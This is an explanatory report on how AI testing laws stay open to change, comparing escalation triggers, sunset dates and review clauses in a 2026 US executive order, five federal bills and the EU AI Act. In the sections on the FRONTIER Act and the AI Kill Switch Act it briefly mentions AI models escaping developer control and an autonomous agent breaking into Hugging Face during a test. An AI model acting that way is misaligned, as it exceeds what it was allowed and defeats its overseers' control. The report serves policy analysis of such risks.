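# Escalation triggers, sunset dates and mandatory reviews in AI testing laws

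## What an access-only testing law is, and three ways to keep it open to change

Under an AI testing law, a government examines powerful AI models, usually before developers release them. These laws differ most in what officials may do once they have the results. An access-only law requires developers to let the government test a model or see information about it, but gives the government no power to approve or refuse release. An approval power is legal authority to forbid, delay or set conditions on a model's release. Licensing is the form of approval power that makes release unlawful without prior permission.

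An access-only law can be a compromise between people who want licensing and people who want no new rules, and neither group necessarily wants it to last. Drafters have three main ways to keep such a law open to change. An escalation trigger brings in stronger powers when a stated event occurs, a sunset clause sets a date on which the law expires, and a review clause creates a duty to re-examine the law.

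### One release under two laws

Suppose a company called Northlight finishes training a model named Heron and plans to release it on 1 May. The country has an access-only law with a 30-day testing period, so Northlight gives the testing agency access to the model on 1 April. By 20 April, the testers find that Heron can, with very little human help, break into a program that many hospitals use. They send Northlight a written report of this finding.

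Northlight may now add safeguards, warn the maker of the hospital software, postpone the release, or do nothing. It can lawfully release the model on 1 May even if it does nothing. The agency could have fined Northlight for hiding the model or refusing access, and it can alert the hospitals, but it cannot stop the release. Still, the law gives the hospitals ten days' warning they would not otherwise have had, and a company that ignores a written government warning may find it harder to defend itself in court if somebody is hurt.

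Under an approval power, the first three weeks are the same, with the same testers, flaw and report. But on 20 April the agency can order Northlight to hold Heron back until it fixes the problem, or to offer it only to vetted security firms. If Northlight releases the model anyway, it breaks the law.

The wording of the approval power matters most when the agency is slow. Suppose the testers are short of staff and have reached no conclusion by 1 May. If the agency can only issue a stop order, Heron is released, whereas under licensing it has to wait for approval, even if it is harmless. People who favor licensing tend to think of the case where officials knew of a danger and could only write a letter about it. Opponents think of a harmless model that is held back because an office is busy or an official dislikes the company.

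### Which models such a law covers

Testing laws aim at frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their day. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* defines a frontier model as one that learns from large datasets and can handle complex tasks such as generating code. Its examples include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. This definition would be far too broad for a legal test, because many ordinary models also fit it.

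Many drafters therefore use a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the computers run. If Northlight's country sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and training Heron took 3 × 10^26, the law covers Heron. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, traces the high thresholds common in US bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order. Some bills add a test of training cost or revenue. The European Union's thresholds are lower, and its regulators can also designate smaller models.

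When a law's threshold is a count of operations, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and nobody has to test the model to learn whether the law applies. But the count is only a proxy for capability, so the law can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently and cover a larger one that isn't very capable. A drafter can instead define coverage by what a model can do, which is closer to the actual concern but requires someone to evaluate the model first.

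### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US federal government chose a threshold based on capability. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

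The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end at release to those partners, but Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) and other press accounts describe the framework as covering the period before public release, which may come much later.

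The order doesn't require any developer to take part, so it is weaker than an access-only law as defined above, which obliges developers to give testers access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, also works through voluntary agreements. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as signatories.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Those terms cover most ways of requiring official permission in advance. But the disclaimer applies only to "this section", and section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws already give agencies, including over export control. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government issued an export control directive that, according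 to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Mythos was also the reason for the order. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and officials spent the spring arguing about what to do. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early unsigned draft would have made review mandatory. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recalls that some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. By late May the draft already included the disclaimer of licensing, but Trump still pulled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks campaigned against it overnight. The draft had allowed up to 90 days of access and companies had pushed for 14,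 Geo News reported, so the final 30 was a compromise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which others can download and run. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September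 the White House announced a further "super intelligence" order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The worry that a weak law hardens, and its mirror image

People who want licensing have a reason to be wary of an access-only law, even if they think it better than nothing, because it may become hard to change once in force. The agency hires people who are good at testing models, and doesn't need people who can write a license refusal and defend it in court. Its access depends partly on companies' goodwill, so its managers learn to avoid fights with them. Northlight builds a compliance team and a release calendar around the 30 days. A stronger rule would make it pay for compliance again, so a company that once opposed the law now has a reason to defend it unchanged. Legislators have many other things to do, and anyone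 who proposes a stronger bill in the fourth year will have to explain what was wrong with the law Congress already passed.

This argument is about how institutions tend to behave, and there is little direct evidence for it from AI law. CSIS found that modest state laws which mirror industry practice have passed while the most demanding proposals failed. Hardening could explain that pattern, but a lack of majority support for anything stronger in the first place would explain it equally well. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a related complaint about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. He said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a House draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". If he is right, a weak federal law could also stop the states from trying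 something stronger, so the hardening would spread beyond Congress.

Legislators can still amend an access-only law, and three years of test results might give them the evidence they lacked. An agency that has tested forty models is also better prepared to run a licensing system than a new one. Debate continued after the June order, and by November two House members had introduced a bill for mandatory NSA reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But five months is a short time, and a voluntary order gives companies much less to adapt to than a statute would.

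Opponents of licensing fear the opposite, that a temporary testing law will grow into licensing without anyone deciding that it should. In the Northlight example, the company gives the agency access in the first year because the law requires it, and releases its models on schedule. In the second year, the defense ministry starts asking suppliers for a letter from the testers. In the third, the agency asks for another month with each model, and Northlight agrees because it wants to keep its contracts. By then no large developer releases a model without the letter, although the legislature never voted to require one.

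Several commentators saw the beginnings of this in the June order. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, said the order falls short of a mandatory approval regime but "appears intended to promote a similar result through voluntary participation". TechTarget noted that participation might become an unofficial requirement for government contractors. The Next Web wrote that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day preview together made a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly challenge. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use the government's role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which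 Anthropic was fighting in court. These are all inferences from the order's design and the government's other dealings with the companies, and they don't establish that officials have used the framework to hold back a release.

Both worries can come true at once, an outcome that probably neither side would choose. The written law might stay weak for a decade while informal pressure on developers grows. The country would then have something like licensing, but without published standards or a right of appeal.

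### Three clauses and their defaults

Both fears concern the default, meaning what the law will be if the legislature does nothing. A legislature needs majorities, floor time and usually an executive's signature to pass a bill, but it needs none of these to leave a matter alone, so the side that prefers the default can wait. The three devices set different defaults, shown here with one invented sentence for each.

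An escalation trigger is a clause that activates a stronger duty or power when a stated condition is met:

> If the Director finds that any covered model can disable a regional power grid without human help, then starting 90 days after that finding, no developer may release a covered model without the Director's approval.

This is a capability trigger because the condition is something an AI model is found able to do. The finding is the formal determination, by a named official or body, that the condition has been met. If the legislature does nothing after a finding, licensing begins on the ninetieth day. The access-only law stays in force if the Director never makes a finding, even if a model with that ability exists. The clause moves the later decision from the legislature to the Director. Whether that counts as licensing "without a fresh decision" is disputed. The legislature did vote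 for licensing, but in advance, perhaps with different members and without knowing which model would trigger it.

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it:

> This Act ceases to have effect on 31 December 2029.

If the legislature does nothing, the law lapses, and in January 2030 Northlight can release Heron's successor without showing it to anybody. To prevent this, the legislature must pass a reauthorization, which renews the law with or without changes. For an opponent of licensing, the sunset is good protection against the law's slow growth, at least on paper. For a supporter it is a gamble, because it reopens the subject but leaves no testing law at all if the legislature deadlocks. The effect also depends on which provision expires. When a ban on licensing or the preemption of state law lapses, a limit on regulators is removed. The House draft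 that Roll Call described would end preemption after three years.

A review clause obliges an agency or legislature to re-examine a law by a set date:

> By 1 March 2029 the Secretary shall report to the legislature on whether to end this Act, keep it, or replace it with a licensing requirement.

With a mandatory review, the law stays the same unless the legislature changes it. If the Secretary strongly recommends licensing but the legislature does not act on the report, Northlight's obligations on 2 March are the same as they were in February. A review alone informs legislators and perhaps makes its findings embarrassing to ignore.

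Drafters can give a review more force. A fast-track procedure guarantees that the legislature will vote on a review's recommendation within a set time, usually without amendment, so a committee can't block it by failing to act. A hammer clause automatically imposes a stated rule if an agency misses a deadline to write its own. For example, the Act might require the Secretary to issue testing standards by 1 March 2028, and provide that until they exist every developer must wait 60 days before release. The Secretary, and any developer that wants to release sooner, would then have a reason to want the standards finished.

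Executive Order 14409 has no escalation trigger, expiry date or review clause. By default, it stays in force until a president changes or revokes it. That can happen very quickly, as when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. Congress could also replace the order with a statute. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members were still rewriting their AI bills at the start of December.

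## What the US federal AI bills provide

Five proposals from the 119th Congress, four introduced bills and one discussion draft, directly address the testing or release of powerful AI models. None had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Their wording still matters, because members who return to a subject tend to start from their last text.

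Two of the proposals contain an expiry date and several require reports, but none has an escalation trigger that would turn a testing law into licensing for every covered model. Where officials get a stronger power, they either have it from the start or can use it against one model or company at a time.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is the oldest of the federal bills and the closest to an access-only law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It applies to AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Section 4 requires their developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and to hand over what the Secretary of Energy requests, which may include code, training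 data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody may deploy such a system, by sale or open-source release, without meeting both duties. The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day.

The ban on release depends on whether a developer takes part in the program, not on the test result, which makes it different from licensing. In the earlier example, Northlight could release Heron whatever the testers reported. The Secretary could still cause some delay, because the bill puts no time limit on testing and a developer that still owes the department an answer isn't in compliance. A Secretary who wanted to hold a model back could keep making requests, although a developer would presumably go to court once they went beyond what the program needs.

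Section 5(c), "Plan for Permanent Framework", contains the review clause. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI, which must include licensing requirements, standards, certification procedures and ideas for monitoring AI hardware. The review isn't neutral, because it covers what the licensing rules should be and not whether licensing is needed. That suits people who want licensing, but opponents can fairly complain that the bill settles the question before testing starts. A Secretary who opposed licensing could still recommend very light requirements. Separately, the program must develop options in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, and the bill names nationalization as one of them.

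The first plan would rest on limited evidence. The department has 90 days to set up the program, and if it uses all of them, 270 days remain for testing, analysis and writing. Later versions would draw on more evidence, since the Secretary must update the plan at least once a year while the program runs.

The bill does not require Congress to act on these plans. It requires no committee hearing and creates no fast-track procedure. Congress could receive the original plan and six yearly updates, all recommending licensing, and then let the program expire without ever voting on licensing.

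Section 5(d) ends the program seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, but leaves section 4 in place. Read literally, section 4 would still forbid release by any developer that doesn't take part in the program, even though taking part would no longer be possible. A court would probably decide that the duty to take part ends with the program, because the alternative is an accidental ban on every large new model. Section 4 also has no start date, and the department may need 90 days to set up the program, which leaves a similar gap at the beginning. One added sentence could fix each problem.

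S. 2938 also allows for the compute threshold going out of date. The Secretary can write a rule broadening or narrowing the definition of covered systems, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval. That requires passage by both chambers and normally the president's signature. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations, the old threshold stays in place until Congress acts.

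### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026. It would have private auditors do most of the checking. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to hire a private independent verification organization (IVO) to check whether they follow the plan and whether it is good enough. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, but the draft would not require licenses for models.

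Section 121 would preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and the preemption would end three years after enactment. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft defines "development" broadly, covering whatever a developer does or directs before deployment. The sponsors' summary applies the three-year limit only to section 121 and gives no end date for the developers' duties, the audits or the whistleblower protections.

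A summary can leave out provisions, and the effect of the sunset depends on whether it covers only preemption or also the federal duties and audits. If only preemption ends and Congress does nothing, the federal duties stay in force and the states regain their power to add to them. Developers would have to persuade Congress to renew the limit on the states, while people who want stricter rules could wait. If the duties and audits ended on the same day, companies would be left with whatever rules the states had passed or were ready to pass.

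The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. When an authorization runs out, the agency continues to exist, but its supporters have to ask for money again, which gives Congress an informal occasion to review its work. The only formal review of AI regulation in the summary leans toward deregulation. Section 122 would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to identify federal rules that affect AI innovation or unduly burden AI infrastructure. Section 301 would postpone an older sunset, moving the end date of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 from 2025 to 2035.

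In its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defended the design, arguing that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and that state attorneys general would share in enforcement, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and Roll Call reported that his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

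### The FRONTIER Act's duties, thresholds and reviews

On 23 July, three House members from each party, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the broader framework from June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nine sections, and none of them ends the Act or any of its duties on a set date. Under the bill, only individual emergency orders expire.

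The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three groups. Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model at release. The count includes later substantial modifications as well as the original training, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a risk framework, have a yearly outside audit and keep its registration current. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must hire a licensed IVO, which reports to the government at least every six months.

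Officials receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally (usually every three months), and the IVOs' assessments, but government testers get no general right to examine a model before release. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, writes the rules and licenses the IVOs.

The Act requires several reviews and reports, but none of the reports leads to a vote. The Under Secretary must review the rules for risk frameworks every year and, from 2028, send Congress a yearly report on incidents. The GAO must report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry, and recommend changes.

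Every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether to increase the coverage thresholds and publish the reasons. She has no power to lower them. This is odd because, under the criteria in the same subsection, she must cover the models that present catastrophic risk and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. More efficient training would usually be a reason to lower a threshold. Suppose that in 2030 Northlight builds a model as dangerous as Heron with 8 × 10^25 operations. If its training falls below the threshold, the Act doesn't cover the model, and the Under Secretary can't change that even if the danger is clear.

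A power to raise the threshold but not lower it is defensible. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies and university projects, and an official who can only raise it can't extend her own authority. S. 2938 also requires Congress to approve any extension of coverage, but it has an official propose one. The FRONTIER Act's two-year review can find that the threshold should rise or stay the same, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tell Congress that it should fall.

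### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 contains an escalation trigger that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, if the Secretary finds that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act lists the ways this could happen, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

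This is an approval power, but it covers only the developer and models named in the order, along with modified versions of those models and later models that learned substantially from them. Every other developer can still release models without permission.

Suppose that the Secretary serves a provisional order on Northlight on 1 May, stopping the release of Heron. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to do this, but must first give Northlight notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. Northlight has ten days, until 11 May, to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. If Northlight asks on the last day, the decision may come as late as 10 June. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 June, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier, which gives Northlight a reason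 to ask quickly.

To keep Heron off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, so an order issued on 12 June ends on 10 September. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The Act doesn't cap the number of renewals, so Heron could stay off the market for years, but only if the Secretary justifies it in writing about four times a year. If the Secretary misses a deadline, the order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

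These short periods help protect developers from orders that stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply, but court review is limited. Except on constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, so Northlight might lose 45 days of sales without court review. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and filing a case doesn't suspend it. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

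People who want licensing will instead object that the Secretary never has to act. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider it. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days but no notice when the Secretary declines to issue one. A Secretary who opposes regulation could leave section 8 unused for a whole term.

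Section 8 also makes these orders the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is directly relevant to the fear of unofficial licensing. If an agency used another statute to hold back a model mainly because of such a risk, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could go to court. But the government could argue that it acted on a different ground, for example that the export control directive of June 2026 was about foreign access to the models. So the clause would probably discourage informal pressure but not prevent it entirely.

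### Preemption without an end date

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The bar has no end date. The June 2026 draft would have preempted a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

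Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but objected to this one. Carson said that the preemption would take effect immediately while the market for private auditors "will take years to set up". The dates in the bill mostly support him. If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 30 June to write the rules for IVOs. Even if she licensed an IVO that day, very large developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one. Large developers would have a year to publish their risk frameworks. Some federal protection would exist in the meantime, because the emergency powers and the reporting requirements for new models would take effect immediately. States might also argue that their existing laws survive because the obligations in them aren't "new", a word the Act doesn't define. But the Act bans states from enforcing such rules as well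 as adopting them, which suggests that it covers older laws too.

Debate over the three-year version continued after the bill had dropped it. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticized a three-year preemption provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Keith attributes the provision to the FRONTIER bill, but the three years come from the June draft. Fiefia's objection would apply even more strongly to the July text, which has no end date. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, replied that the aim is a harmonized national approach, not preemption for its own sake. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is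 extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

By then Trahan had changed her position. On 19 November she released a revised section-by-section summary that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published new bill text by the end of November.

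If federal law set only a floor, the missing end date would matter much less, because states could go further at any time. The difficulty would be deciding which state laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For example, a state might give developers 15 days to report an incident, against 72 hours in the federal bill, but apply the duty to many more companies. Courts would need a rule for deciding whether such a law is more protective overall. Industry would also lose most of the uniformity it wanted from preemption.

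### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It is the only one of the five proposals that makes government review a normal step before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

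The review lasts 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the government can extend it once, by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer says the government should test a model and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes". This would give the government the power to approve releases, although he says the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

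Unlike strict licensing, it lets the developer release the model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. If Northlight gives the NSA access to Heron on 1 April and the agency uses its extension, the review has to end by 31 May. After that date Northlight may release Heron, even if the testers were about to report a serious flaw. The rule protects developers from slow reviews, but it also makes the strength of the law depend on how many testers the NSA can hire. A developer might even gain by answering questions slowly, unless the regulations pause the deadline while information is missing.

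Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act disagree, since their bill relies on private verifiers. Published accounts of Gottheimer's bill mention no expiry date, later review or trigger for stronger powers. He and Lawler have also introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents.

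### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with systems already in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write rules within 90 days requiring companies to keep the ability to shut such systems down.

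The bill's trigger is a covered incident, which a company must report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department can then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defies an emergency order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Because of how the bill defines an incident, its trigger could miss the event that inspired it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* records that Lieu cited this breach as a reason for urgency. But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The breach began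 inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach, and DHS might have had no incident to act on.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Several sponsors hoped to use the weeks between the election and the new Congress to pass their bills, including Lieu with his shutdown bill. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, Obernolte hoped to pass his summer bill before Democrats take over the House. The report describes a bill that includes $100 million a year for a standards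 center, which fits the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act. Party leaders gave their clearest support to a different kind of AI measure, limits on chip exports, which both the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader backed adding to the annual defense bill.

The incoming Democratic leaders had not agreed on a testing bill or on who should write one. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen on 1 December to remain Democratic leader. Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but Schumer had not said whether he did. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, was drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". He accepts federal preemption in principle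 but would reject a bill that stops states from going further. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

The law firm forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) points to support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to have risk frameworks, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a bill would need Republican votes as well as the president's signature. A bill with Republican sponsors therefore has a better chance, but Trahan may lose hers if Obernolte rejects her revision.

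The table compares the five proposals. For the American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, "none reported" means that published accounts of those bills mention no such clause.

| Proposal | Escalation trigger | Sunset | Review | Default outcome | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | None | Testing program ends after 7 years unless Congress renews it | Plan within 360 days that must cover licensing requirements, then yearly updates; no duty to vote | Testing ends and no licensing follows | Introduced September 2025 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
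| Great American AI Act draft | None in the sponsors' summary | Preemption ends after 3 years; the summary gives no end date for duties, audits or whistleblower protection | GAO report on federal rules that burden AI | States regain their power over AI development; on the summary's account, federal duties continue | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk allows an order against a named developer and model | None for the Act; orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Thresholds every 2 years, upward only; yearly reports to Congress | Duties and preemption continue; each order lapses without a fresh finding | House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
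| American AI Security Act | None reported; review before release applies from the start | None reported | None reported | The review duty continues; a developer may release a model if the government is late | Introduced 10 November 2026; House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence Committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident allows DHS to order a slowdown or shutdown | None reported | None reported | The system keeps running unless DHS acts | House Homeland Security Committee |

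## What the EU AI Act and US state laws provide

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and California and New York adopted laws on frontier models in 2025. None of the three laws has a trigger that would impose licensing if a stated event occurred. The EU Act has a threshold that officials can change, powers that renew automatically every five years and a long schedule of reviews. The state laws rely more on yearly recommendations and on duties with delayed start dates.

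### Which models the EU rules cover

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Developers, which the Act calls providers, must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, gives two main ways for a model to enter this class. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools.

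The 10^25 threshold is a small escalation trigger, because stronger duties begin when a model crosses it, without an official finding. Designation is closer to a capability trigger, since the Commission must first decide that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the top class.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the usual American one. Northlight's Heron, at 3 × 10^26 operations, is thirty times the EU threshold, which would also cover the efficiently trained model of 8 × 10^25 operations that the FRONTIER Act might miss. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning of it. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so the office may hear about a model before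 training ends.

### Why this is neither access-only nor licensing

Suppose Northlight notifies the AI Office while Heron is still in training. The notice doesn't start a waiting period, so the company can release Heron in Europe on 1 May without a reply. In June the office asks about the model's cyber capabilities, and the answers don't resolve its questions. Under Article 92, the office can then evaluate Heron itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and that a provider that refuses faces fines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces wording that also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the scientists. The words "in particular" mean that the office doesn't have to wait for an alert.

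If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that Northlight reduce the risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with Northlight. If Northlight offers safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

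The Act is more than an access-only law because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, which is an approval power. But it isn't a licensing law, because release is lawful until the Commission acts, so Heron stays on sale if the AI Office is short of staff.

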